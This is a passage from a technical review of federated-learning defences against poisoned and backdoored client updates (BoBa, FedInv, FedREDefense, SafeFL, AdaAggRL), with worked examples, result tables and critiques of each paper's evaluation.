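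The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the basic attack, malicious clients train on poisoned data without disguising their updates. In the alternating attack, they also keep their updates close to honest ones. The distributed attack splits the trigger among several clients, and in the sybil attack all malicious clients send the same model. Of the defences, FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the server computes from its own data, and CONTRA lowers the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously well aligned with each other.

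| Attack | No defence | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | CONTRA | BoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 69.2 | 99.4 | 59.7 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 0.2 |
| Basic | 96.0 | 100 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 0.3 |
| Distributed | 17.8 | 40.6 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 35.4 | 0.9 |
| Sybil | 62.7 | 88.0 | 53.1 | 65.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 0.4 |

On Fashion-MNIST, BoBa reduced the attack success rate from between 45.2% and 82.8% to at most 0.1%. On MNIST it reduced the rate to zero, but three of the four attacks had succeeded at most 12.2% of the time without a defence. Under attack, BoBa's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.3% to 71.7%, two to three points above plain averaging and higher than every other defence's. On the other two datasets, its accuracy was within about a point of plain averaging. Without an attack, BoBa reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and plain averaging reached 71.1%.

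The abstract gives attack success rates below 0.001, or 0.1%, but all four CIFAR-10 results are higher, though the difference hardly matters in practice. The low rates are more puzzling, because a model with 71% accuracy mislabels 29% of pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3% of pictures would receive the attacker's target label by accident. The attackers may have chosen a target that the model rarely confuses with the original class.

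The choice of competitors makes BoBa look better. Wang and colleagues discuss DeepSight as a method that clusters clients with similar training data, but don't compare BoBa with it. CONTRA is the only competitor designed for uneven data. FLTrust was probably at a disadvantage because the server had just 60 clean examples from three of the ten classes.

The data was also fairly even across clients. At the default $p = 0.4$, 60% of it was spread evenly, so even the most specialised client had some examples of every class, and no client was in client 9's position. Wang and colleagues varied the skew and found that attack success stayed low throughout, while accuracy fell as skew increased. They don't report how the clients with the rarest data fared.

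The clearest evidence that grouping helps comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues ran the similarity checks both on all clients together and within BoBa's clusters. Clustering lowered attack success for every version of the check. It raised accuracy when the check used the updates, alone or with the second-to-last layer's outputs, but lowered accuracy when the check used only those outputs.

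### Attackers who know the defence

Wang and colleagues count the sybil attack as one test of BoBa against an attacker who knows how it works. But with 5 malicious clients among 50 and 10 clients picked at random each round, 74% of rounds include at most one attacker, so no collusion is possible in them. Only about 5% of rounds, or roughly three out of 60, include three or more. In another test, they raised the share of malicious clients and found that BoBa worked well as long as that share stayed below 30%.

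In the second adaptive test, the attackers convinced the server that they had enough data for every class. Attack success was 0.0004, compared with 0.00015 for the ordinary alternating attack, and the attackers' trust stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the small increase to chance. The attack's failure isn't surprising, since the membership limit is designed to make this strategy useless.

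Attackers may be more dangerous if they all claim the same few classes. When a cluster is too large, the server first removes the clients that belong to the most clusters, so attackers who appear in few clusters tend to stay. Five attackers who filled five of the six places in a cluster would get about three votes each, as many as the average honest client. This would rarely work when the server picks 10 of 50 clients at random. It is more realistic in the federations BoBa is meant for, where a few companies or hospitals all take part in every round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many other adaptive attacks are possible and leave them to future work.

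Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that BoBa becomes slow with thousands of clients, because the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the number of clients. They suggest splitting the clients at random into separate groups. A thousand clients form 499,500 pairs, but ten groups of 100 form only 49,500 in total. They expect no loss of security, but small groups vary more in their share of attackers, and a rare class with ten clients in the whole federation might have only one in each group.

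## FedInv: building an artificial dataset for each client and comparing them

*FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete artificial dataset for each client, whereas BoBa's server reduces each client's data to a list of classes. FedInv's server uses gradient inversion, a method first developed as a privacy attack, to search for inputs whose gradient matches the client's update. It then measures how much the artificial datasets differ from one another and excludes clients whose datasets are unusually far from the others or unusually close to them. The server needs no real data for this.

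### Gradient inversion

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that someone who knows the current model $w$ and sees a client's gradient $g$ can sometimes recover the training example behind it. The attacker starts with random numbers as a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$, and computes the gradient that this pair would produce. Gradient descent then adjusts the pair, while the model stays fixed, to bring the dummy gradient closer to the real one:

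$$(x'^*, y'^*) = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \lVert \nabla\ell(w; x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

In the one-parameter model from the first section, with $w=1$, the example $x=2$, $y=6$ gives a gradient of −8. Suppose the attacker knows the label and starts with a dummy input of 1. The dummy gradient is (1 − 6) × 1 = −5. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the input to 1.24 and the gradient to −5.9, and further steps bring the input to 2 and the gradient to −8.

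However, an input of 4 with the label 6 also gives −8, and so does an input of 1 with the label 9, so one number is not enough to determine the data. A neural network's gradient has thousands or millions of numbers, which can rule out most of the wrong answers.

Zhu, Liu and Han recovered pictures of digits, house numbers, objects and faces almost exactly, as well as most of the words in three sentences. This was easier because the models were untrained and the batches small. The search takes the gradient of a gradient, so they had to replace ReLU with a smooth function. Larger batches took longer, and the recovered examples could come out in any order.

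Later attacks still minimise the same kind of difference, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). They have improved mostly by adding assumptions, such as a preference for smooth images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists newer attacks that use generative models to steer the search towards realistic data, or combine information leaked over several rounds.

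### What FedInv changes

A FedInv client trains for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$ examples, so with $n_k$ examples it takes $En_k/B$ steps. The server knows only the total update $\delta_k$, and solves

$$x_k^* = \arg\min_{x'} \left\lVert \nabla\ell(w_t; x', y') - s^{t}\,\frac{\delta_k}{E\,n_k/B} \right\rVert^2$$

The fraction is the average change per local step. In the MNIST test, each client trained on about 3,000 examples for ten epochs in batches of 100, so the server averaged over 300 steps. The real gradients came from 300 successive versions of the model, whereas the dummy gradient comes only from the global model. *Geminio* (2024) reports that extra local epochs weaken its own inversion attack for this reason. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) simulates the client's local steps within the search, which is more faithful to the client's training.

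Updates get smaller as the global model converges, which would make all dummy datasets look alike. The factor $s^t$ compensates for this, where $t$ is the round and $s$ is a number that the server's operator has to tune. With $s = 1.2$, the factor is 1.2 in the first round, 38 in the twentieth and about 83 million in the hundredth, so a long training run would need a different schedule.

In FedInv, the server also picks the dummy labels at random and keeps them fixed instead of searching for them. Zhao and colleagues had already shown with iDLG that the true label of a single example is easy to read from its gradient, but FedInv doesn't use this. A perfect gradient match doesn't mean that the dummy data resemble the client's. In the one-parameter model, a server that fixed the label at 9 could match the gradient of −8 perfectly with an input of 1 or 8, although the real input was 2.

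As printed, the formula makes a resemblance even less likely because it omits the two operations that turn an update back into a gradient: dividing by the learning rate and reversing the sign. In the example, the target would be 0.8 instead of −8. The server can still compare clients because it treats them all the same way. It starts every search from the same random inputs and subtracts them at the end, leaving only the changes that each client's update caused.

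The server ignores the final mismatch between the dummy gradient and its target. FedREDefense, a later method, uses a mismatch of this kind as its main evidence that a client is malicious.

### Comparing two dummy datasets

FedInv compares dummy datasets with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, gives an example with four piles of earth in a row, with 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls, which have to become piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The plan that needs the least work moves two shovelfuls from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third and one from the fourth to the third. Each of these five shovelfuls moves one place, so the distance is 5.

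*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives a shortcut for computing the distance between two equally long lists of numbers, which is to sort both lists and average the gaps between numbers in the same position. Suppose one pixel has the values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 in one client's three dummy images of a class, and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in another's. The sorted lists are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, 0.4, 0.9. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the distance is their average, 0.2.

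FedInv makes this comparison for every label and every feature (a pixel or sensor measurement) and adds up the results:

$$W(i,j) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{d=1}^{m} \text{Wass}\big(x_i^{c,d},\, x_j^{c,d}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{c,d}$ is the list of values that feature $d$ takes in client $i$'s dummy examples with label $c$. MNIST has ten labels and 784 pixels, so each pair of clients requires 7,840 small comparisons.

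The order of the dummy images within a class doesn't affect the result. But the sum also doesn't depend on which pixel values occur together in an image. If one dataset contains the two-pixel images (0, 0) and (1, 1) and another contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), each pixel takes the values 0 and 1 in both datasets. The distance between the datasets is therefore zero, even though they have no image in common.

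### Two rounds of clustering

The server scores each client using that client's distances to all the others. It splits these distances into two groups by 2-median clustering, which places each distance with the nearer of two medians. The score is the sum of the distances in the larger group. Zhao, Sun and colleagues illustrate this with four clients.

| Client | Distances to the others | Larger group | Score |
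|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.5 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.8 | 1.2, 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.3, 1.5, 2.7 | 1.3, 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.8, 2.7 | 2.8, 2.7 | 5.5 |

The server then clusters the scores in the same way and averages the updates from the larger group, here clients 1, 2 and 3. If at most $F$ of the $N$ clients are malicious, the server keeps no more than $N-F$ numbers in each round of clustering and drops those farthest from the group's median.

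FedInv keeps clients with moderate distances. Zhao, Sun and colleagues argue that the simpler rule of rejecting only the clients with the largest distances can fail under strong label skew. Honest clients with different data may be far apart, and attackers who pursue the same goal can be close to one another. An attacker may also be in the middle of the honest clients, like client 10 in the earlier ten-client example.

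Rejecting very small scores can also exclude honest clients. If most hospitals are specialised and one has a balanced mix of patients, that hospital's dummy data may be closest to everyone else's, and the server could reject it for being too typical. Client 9, the only specialist, would probably fare no better than under the older filters, because its score would be far above the others.

The scores also depend on how many distances are in the larger group. With 20 clients and $F=8$, a client with 12 distances of 5 in that group scores 60, and a client with 10 such distances scores 50. The cap also makes the server leave out at least eight of these 20 clients every round, even when all of them are honest.

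### Tests against backdoors

The main tests had 20 clients, 8 of them malicious, and lasted 20 rounds. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each of the ten classes made up about 80% of the data held by each of two clients. A third dataset, HAR, contains motion measurements from people's phones, labeled with one of six activities. Each of the 20 clients received about 80% of one person's data, and the other clients received the rest.

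The first backdoor attack, BadNet, adds relabeled examples with a trigger to the malicious clients' data in every round, so that they make up 8% of those clients' examples. The second is the scaling attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which the attackers used only in the last round. Among the competing defences, Multi-Krum averages the $N-F$ updates with the lowest Krum scores. LFR keeps the $N-F$ updates that most reduce the loss on clean validation data, so the server must have such data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

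| Defence | BadNet: MNIST | BadNet: Fashion-MNIST | Scaling: MNIST | Scaling: Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 85.53 | 91.14 | 78.31 |
| Multi-Krum | 99.84 | 1.34 | 47.25 | 0.94 |
| LFR | 93.23 | 88.64 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| FLTrust | 87.17 | 55.34 | 1.67 | 3.13 |
| FedInv | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

FedInv's advantage is largest for BadNet on MNIST, where every other defence failed. In the other three cases, Multi-Krum or LFR did about as well. FedInv worked in all four cases and had the highest accuracy in each, between 79.0% and 96.0%.

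The BadNet results without a defence also show that a backdoor can need very little poisoned data when 40% of clients are malicious. This doesn't contradict Rieger and colleagues' minimum of 20%, because plain averaging doesn't limit the length of updates.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues then varied the conditions of the BadNet attack, using milder skew and more poisoned data as the baseline. The attack's success rate against FedInv stayed low as they raised the share of malicious clients from 0% to 40%, varied the share of poisoned examples between 8% and 40%, and moved from evenly split data to strong skew.

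In all of these splits the clients were about equally specialised, which suits FedInv. In the main MNIST test, an honest client shared its main digit with one other client and differed from the remaining 18 by similar amounts, so moderate distances were normal. None of the tests included a single specialised client among clients with varied data.

### Tests against untargeted attacks

Four attacks were meant to lower accuracy: flipped labels, random noise, poisoned data designed to maximise the loss on honest data, and fabricated updates that oppose the honest ones but stay close enough to get past Krum. Zhao, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks and logistic regression models, which have only an output layer.

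LFR was more accurate than FedInv in 10 of the 16 combinations of attack, dataset and model, although the FedInv paper says that FedInv consistently did better than the other methods. The two never differed by more than 1.3 points. With flipped labels on MNIST, for instance, the neural network reached 94.4% accuracy under LFR and 93.5% under FedInv, compared with 68.0% under Multi-Krum and 16.3% without a defence. FedInv's advantage over LFR in these tests is that its server needs no clean data.

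Some of the results without a defence look strange. Random noise reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 0.00%, although guessing would give about 10%. The training may have failed numerically, in which case this figure is a poor measure of the attack's damage.

### Collusion and false reports

In the collusion test, some malicious clients sent random noise to help others get a backdoor past the defense. Noise produces extreme scores, which may mislead the clustering, as in Rieger and colleagues' test of k-means. Zhao, Sun and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients in each role and report that FedInv remained effective in every case.

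The cap probably explains much of this. If three attackers send noise and five plant a backdoor, the larger group may contain 17 clients (the 12 honest ones and the five backdoor attackers). With $F$ set to 8, the server keeps only 12 of these 17, and drops all five attackers if their scores are farthest from the median. With $F$ set to 4, it would keep 16, including at least four of the five attackers. FedInv therefore needs a good estimate of $F$ as well as an honest majority.

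Zhao, Sun and colleagues assume that the attackers also have access to the honest updates and know how FedInv works. The attackers could therefore run the inversion themselves and train updates whose dummy data stay at moderate distances from other clients' dummy data. None of the tests included such an attack.

A simpler weakness is that the server calculates the number of local steps from the number of epochs and batch size that each client reports. Suppose a malicious client trains for ten epochs on 3,000 examples, multiplies its update by ten, and claims batches of 10 instead of 100. The server then divides the update by 3,000 steps instead of 300, which cancels the scaling, so the dummy data are the same as they would have been without it. FedInv doesn't clip the updates it accepts, so the full scaled update would enter the average.

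The server could prevent this lie by setting the number of epochs and the batch size itself, but it also relies on the number of examples the client reports. A client that claimed 30,000 examples instead of 3,000 would hide the scaling just as well and would get more weight in the average.

### Size and cost

The neural network for MNIST is small, with about 63,000 parameters. It also uses a smooth alternative to ReLU, which makes inversion easier. It is an open question whether dummy data from larger models would still separate attackers from honest clients. Valadi and colleagues found that inversion gets harder as image models become more like those used in practice, and that in some cases the gradient difference does not guide the search towards the true image.

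As in BoBa, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, or about 1.5 million single-feature comparisons per round on MNIST. A thousand clients would need 3.9 billion. The server must also run a separate inversion for each client, which took 700 steps in one experiment. AdaAggRL, another inversion-based defence, compares each client with its own past.

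### Do the dummy data reveal anything private?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues call their inversion "privacy-respecting". Their evidence is a figure showing dummy images beside the originals for one client with a batch of ten. They conclude that nobody can infer any private information from the dummy images, because the images are unrecognisable.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the dummy data. Zhao, Sun and colleagues also write that the distances between dummy datasets reflect, to some degree, differences between the clients' real data. If so, the server learns which clients have similar data. In the MNIST test it might pair up clients with the same main digit, and among hospitals it might find those that treat the same disease. A server could learn more by inverting updates from virtual clients with known labels, like those of Ma and colleagues, and checking which of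 them a real client resembles.

A similar dispute arose over dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples. In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that condensed data protect privacy, partly because of how they look. In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) tested the claim with two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by a single picture, one of only two left in its class. They could always tell from models trained on the condensed data which version had been condensed. The result shows why a visual check is weak evidence of privacy, although condensation differs from FedInv's inversion.

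There is better evidence that the server couldn't reconstruct the client's actual pictures. Zhu and colleagues found that none of the privacy attacks they tested effectively exposed client data in realistic federated settings. Valadi and colleagues consider image reconstruction improbable in modern systems, even when the update comes from a single example, as long as the server follows the protocol and has no model of what the client's data look like. FedInv's small, smooth network is more like the early, vulnerable networks, although 300 local steps and random labels make reconstruction harder.

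FedInv needs each client's individual update, which secure aggregation would hide from the server. It does not stop a server that has these updates from also applying the label-recovery methods described earlier or running a stronger inversion attack.

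## FedREDefense: asking whether any dataset could have produced the update

*FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) detects malicious clients solely by how well synthetic data can reproduce their updates, which FedInv ignores. For each client, the server tries to build a small synthetic dataset that reproduces the client's update when a model trains on it. If even the best dataset it finds produces a very different update, the server treats the client's update as made up and expels the client.

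The test targets fabricated updates. A client that really trains on mislabeled or backdoored data can pass, because a dataset produced its update.

### Building the synthetic dataset

The method applies dataset condensation to each client separately. The server keeps ten synthetic examples for each client, about 2% of the number of real ones, and improves them in a loop:

1. It starts with pictures of random noise and with labels set to zero.
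2. It trains a copy of the global model on the ten examples for five gradient steps.
3. It compares the copy's total change with the client's update.
4. It adjusts the pictures and labels slightly to reduce the difference, then returns to step 2.

The server also optimizes the learning rate $\alpha$ of the simulated training. A client with 500 pictures and batches of 32 takes 16 steps in one pass through its data, but the simulation has only five steps to move the model as far. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ starts at 0.05, 50 times the clients' learning rate.

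Unlike in FedInv, each simulated step starts from the model that the previous step produced, as in real training. If $\tilde D$ is the synthetic dataset, the simulation starts at $\hat w_0 = w_t$ and repeats

$$\hat w_{j+1} = \hat w_j - \alpha\,\nabla\ell(\hat w_j; \tilde D)$$

After five steps, the reconstruction error for client $k$ is

$$e_k = \frac{\lVert (\hat w_5 - w_t) - \delta_k \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta_k \rVert^2}$$

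For example, if the client's update is (3, 4) and the simulated one is (3, 2), the error is 4/25, or 0.16. A perfect reproduction has an error of 0, and a simulation that leaves the model unchanged has an error of 1. If the simulated update has the length that minimizes the error for its direction, the error is $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two updates. In that case, an error of 0.18 corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees, and an error of 0.97 to about 80 degrees.

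The test would be useless for the one-parameter model from the first section, because a single example can reproduce almost any update to one number. It works for larger models because the server has far fewer numbers to adjust than to match. Ten CIFAR-10 pictures, their labels and the learning rate come to 30,821 numbers, while the model in the experiments has more than a million parameters, so the server cannot reproduce most possible updates. Experiments show that it can reproduce honest ones, but this has not been proved.

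### Setting the threshold

Xie and colleagues measured these average reconstruction errors:

| Update | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Fang | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Min-Max | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Min-Sum | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Distributed backdoor, scaled | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Backdoor, scaled | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

CINIC adds shrunken pictures from the ImageNet collection to CIFAR-10. The Fang attack pushes the model away from where honest clients are taking it. Min-Max and Min-Sum do the same, but limit the fake update's distance from the honest ones so that it doesn't stand out. In the two backdoor attacks, malicious clients train on data containing a trigger and then triple their updates.

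Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, between the errors of honest and malicious clients. They could see both groups' errors, but a real server doesn't know in advance what errors its attackers will have. The average error of honest clients also doubles from CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST, so a threshold that suits one task may not suit another.

### What the server keeps between rounds

The server saves each client's synthetic examples and starts the next round's search from them, assuming that the client's data have hardly changed. It also stops the search as soon as the error drops below 0.6, because it only has to determine whether the error is below the threshold.

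These shortcuts eliminate most of the server's adjustments. In a CIFAR-10 test, the server made an average of 2.4 adjustments per client per round, compared with 60.9 when it made 500 in a client's first round and 60 in every later one. After the first round, an honest client usually needed only one or two. The server makes up to 1,500 adjustments before giving up on a fabricated update, but it does this only once per malicious client.

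Expulsion is permanent, so even a low false positive rate does serious harm. If the server wrongly flagged each honest client in 0.1% of rounds, it would expel about 39% of honest clients over 500 rounds.

### Judging each client alone

FedREDefense computes each client's error from only the global model and that client's own update, so adding more malicious clients doesn't change the other clients' errors. The median and the clustering methods described earlier compare clients with one another, so a malicious majority can determine what looks normal.

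For the same reason, clients don't need to have similar data. Client 9, the honest specialist in the earlier ten-client example, did badly under nearly every earlier method because no other client held rare classes. To pass FedREDefense, it only has to send an update that ten synthetic pictures of rare classes can reproduce. But client 10, the attacker, would also pass if it had really trained on backdoored data.

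### Results against fabricated and scaled updates

The main tests had 100 clients, 28 of them malicious, with labels distributed very unevenly across clients (a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$). Every client took part in all 500 rounds. Besides the five attacks in the table above, Xie and colleagues tested LIE, which shifts the average honest update by a multiple of the standard deviation, and MPAF, which pulls the global model towards a random one.

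FedREDefense detected all malicious clients in their first round, for every attack and dataset, and never expelled an honest one in 36,000 checks per run (72 honest clients over 500 rounds). By contrast, FLDetector, which looks for updates that are inconsistent over time, misclassified every client on CIFAR-10 in four of the seven attacks.

Detection also stayed perfect on CIFAR-10 when Xie and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients from 8 to 72, the skew from $\alpha = 1$ to $0.05$, local training from one to five epochs, and the share of clients in each round from 10% to 100%. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with attack success rates for the backdoors in brackets.

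| Attack | No defence | Median | FLAME | FedREDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 61.7 |
| Fang | 21.8 | 20.1 | 54.4 | 61.1 |
| Min-Max | 45.3 | 38.6 | 57.3 | 61.1 |
| MPAF | 11.8 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| Distributed backdoor | 59.3 (79.9) | 51.9 (19.0) | 56.7 (0.2) | 60.6 (3.8) |
| Scaled backdoor | 63.9 (92.1) | 51.0 (75.6) | 56.9 (0.2) | 60.8 (4.0) |

FLAME stopped the backdoors too, but it rejected 26% to 29% of the honest clients in an average round, which probably explains its lower accuracy. The 4% attack success under FedREDefense is probably ordinary misclassification, since no malicious update reached the global model.

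None of the seven attacks simply reversed the signs of an honest update, and an attack that did so may be harder to detect. The model gave the earlier dog picture probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse, and the correct label is (0, 1, 0). Changing the label to (1.34, −0.52, 0.18) flips the sign of every $p_s - y_s$ without changing its size, which reverses the whole gradient. No real picture has a label with negative numbers, but a search that allows any numbers as labels could find this one and reproduce the reversed update. Xie and colleagues do not say whether they restrict the synthetic labels to valid probabilities.

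### Real training on bad data

Xie and colleagues state that their method cannot detect data poisoning. To see how much this matters, they had malicious clients change every label to the next class and then train normally. They also tested attackers who know the threshold and use it to scale this poisoned update as much as they can without being caught. The scaling factor was usually between 1 and 2. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy under a fabricated attack on an undefended server.

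| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 61.7 | 52.2 |
| Flipped labels, FedREDefense | 73.0 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Flipped labels with scaling, FedREDefense | 71.6 | 47.0 | 38.7 |
| Min-Sum, no defence | 84.1 | 55.1 | 45.3 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that attacks of this kind do not pose a large threat, but their results only partly support this. Flipped labels did far less damage than the worst fabricated attacks, but on all three datasets they did more damage than Min-Sum, an attack FedREDefense was built to stop. Limiting the length of updates raised accuracy under flipped labels to 83.3% on Fashion-MNIST, but added less than two points on the other two datasets.

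In a more selective version, attackers relabeled one class as another. The final model made this mistake on 7% of the class's pictures on Fashion-MNIST and 18% on the other two datasets. With scaling, the rate on CINIC rose to 31%. Xie and colleagues don't report how often a clean model makes the same mistake.

They also did not test a backdoor without scaling. Both of their backdoor attacks tripled the update, and it is unclear why this raised the error so much. If the server could reproduce the original update perfectly, multiplying it by $\lambda$ would produce an error of $(1-1/\lambda)^2$, which is 0.44 for $\lambda = 3$, but the measured errors were about 0.8. Longer updates may be harder to reproduce in five steps. An attacker can also avoid scaling, and the FedInv tests showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor when many clients are malicious.

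Theory also gives reason to doubt that requiring real training restricts attackers much. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that data poisoning can achieve the effect of any fabricated gradient in certain forms of personalised federated learning, where each client has its own model. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker generates random inputs and labels them using the model it wants the others to learn. The attacker really does train on these examples, so the resulting updates should be reproducible.

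The proof does not cover the single shared model that FedREDefense protects, and it doesn't show that an attacker can match a given harmful update in one round. The errors of about 0.97 suggest that matching one would be difficult, since the closest update the server found was almost at right angles to the fabricated one. But an attacker could instead design a dataset to do as much damage as possible. Xie and colleagues' attackers only flipped labels and scaled the result.

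### A less favourable re-test

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, co-written by Fang, one of FedREDefense's three designers, tested the method again. With 30% of clients malicious, FedREDefense classified between 70% and 99% of clients correctly, depending on the attack and dataset. A filter that flagged nobody would score 70%. When all clients were honest, FedREDefense flagged 22% of them on CIFAR-10. The distributed backdoor succeeded 49% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8% in the original tests.

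FedREDefense also did unexpectedly worse on CIFAR-10 under the LIE attack (78% of clients classified correctly) than when attackers flipped labels (85%). It should do better on LIE, whose updates are fabricated, than on flipped labels, which it is not designed to detect. The reconstruction error apparently did not separate real from fabricated updates in this setup.

Differences in training could explain part of this. The re-test used ResNet-20, a deeper network, and according to its description, each client took one gradient step on one random batch per round. Synthetic examples that reproduced the last batch may not suit the next one, which makes reusing them less effective as a shortcut. The paper doesn't state which threshold or search limits it used for FedREDefense, and it was written to promote a competing method.

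The re-test gave more support to the original claim that label skew has little effect on detection accuracy, which stayed between 72% and 79% for the distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10. The false positives are more worrying, because the original design expels clients permanently. If the server flagged a random 22% of the remaining clients each round, fewer than a tenth would be left after ten rounds. The re-test avoided this by ignoring flagged clients only for the current round.

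FedREDefense was also the slowest method in the comparison. The paper lists 19.5 GB of extra storage for it on CIFAR-10, but ten synthetic images for each of 100 clients need only about 12 MB at standard precision, so most of the 19.5 GB must be used for something else.

The competing method, SafeFL, uses dataset condensation differently. During the first 25 rounds, its server saves the global models and leaves out clients outside the largest cluster. It then creates a single set of 100 synthetic examples, chosen so that training on them leads from one saved model to the one 15 rounds later. In each later round, the server measures every client model's loss on this set. In the better of two versions, it keeps the clients whose losses form the largest cluster.

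This version classified at least 94% of clients correctly in the main tests and 100% on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. It can detect bad data because a model trained on false labels does badly on the synthetic examples, even if the client really trained it. But SafeFL lacks the independence that makes FedREDefense attractive, because it needs an honest majority. A lone specialist like client 9 could also have a high loss on examples that represent everyone else's data. SafeFL still classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly when each held only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but all clients in that test were equally specialised.

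## AdaAggRL and FLTracer: comparing a client with its own past

A server can reduce the risk of rejecting honest clients with unusual data by comparing each client with its own past. A hospital that treats rare diseases this month will probably treat them next month too, so the data the server infers from its updates should stay similar. If the inferred data suddenly changes, an attacker may have taken over the client.

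*FLDetector* (2022) predicts each client's update from its earlier ones and flags clients that repeatedly deviate from the prediction. But even if an honest client's data stay the same, its updates change as the global model improves. AdaAggRL therefore compares artificial data that the server reconstructs from the client's current and past updates. FLTracer also compares a client with its past, but tracks how far each part of the client's update differs from other clients' updates.

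### Reconstructing a client's data in every round

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind BoBa) proposed AdaAggRL, a defence against untargeted attacks. In each round, the server runs a short gradient inversion for every participating client, with 30 steps and 16 dummy images. Unlike FedInv's inversion, this one minimises the angle between the dummy gradient and its target, and adds a small penalty for images that aren't smooth. A pretrained image network then turns each dummy image into a list of features.

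The reconstruction is deliberately rough. On MNIST under one attack, Wang and colleagues found that the global model reached 95.5% accuracy with 10 inversion steps per client and 96.6% with 50. Doubling the number of images to 32 made almost no difference. A rough reconstruction takes little compute, but it leaves open how closely the dummy images reflect the client's real data. As with FedInv, the printed formula omits a sign reversal, but this affects every round in the same way.

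### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two sets of features, the server uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between two distributions' averages that any function from a certain class can produce. In practice, the server doesn't have to search through the functions. It needs only a kernel $k(x,y)$, which measures the similarity of two items. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) covers the standard estimate for samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_m$:

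$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

This is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. A common kernel is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical numbers, 0.61 for numbers 1 apart and 0.14 for numbers 2 apart.

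Suppose each dummy image has one feature, with values of 0 and 2 in the past sample and 1 and 1 in the current one. The average similarity is 0.57 within the past sample, 1 within the current one and 0.61 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, and the MMD is 0.60. Comparing averages would miss the change, because both samples have an average of 1.

MMD can also distinguish the two sets of two-pixel images that FedInv's pixel-by-pixel comparison could not. Their MMD is 0.39 when the same kernel is applied to whole images. However, MMD-based tests lose power as the number of features grows, and AdaAggRL compares long lists of features using only 16 images from each side.

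The server converts each MMD, $d$, into a similarity:

$$S = 2\cos\!\big(\tanh(d/2)\big) - 1$$

| Past values | Current values | MMD | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0, 2 | 5, 7 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

### Learning which similarities to trust

AdaAggRL gives each client four scores:

- the similarity between its current and past dummy data
- the similarity between its current dummy data and the global data, which is the average over all clients in the round
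- the similarity between its past dummy data and the global data
- the quality of the reconstruction, measured as the cosine of the angle between the dummy gradient and its target.

AdaAggRL represents a client's past only by the dummy data from the last round in which the server picked that client. The reconstruction score matters because the similarities mean little if the search for dummy data failed. Two of the scores involve other clients' data, so AdaAggRL does not judge a client by its past alone.

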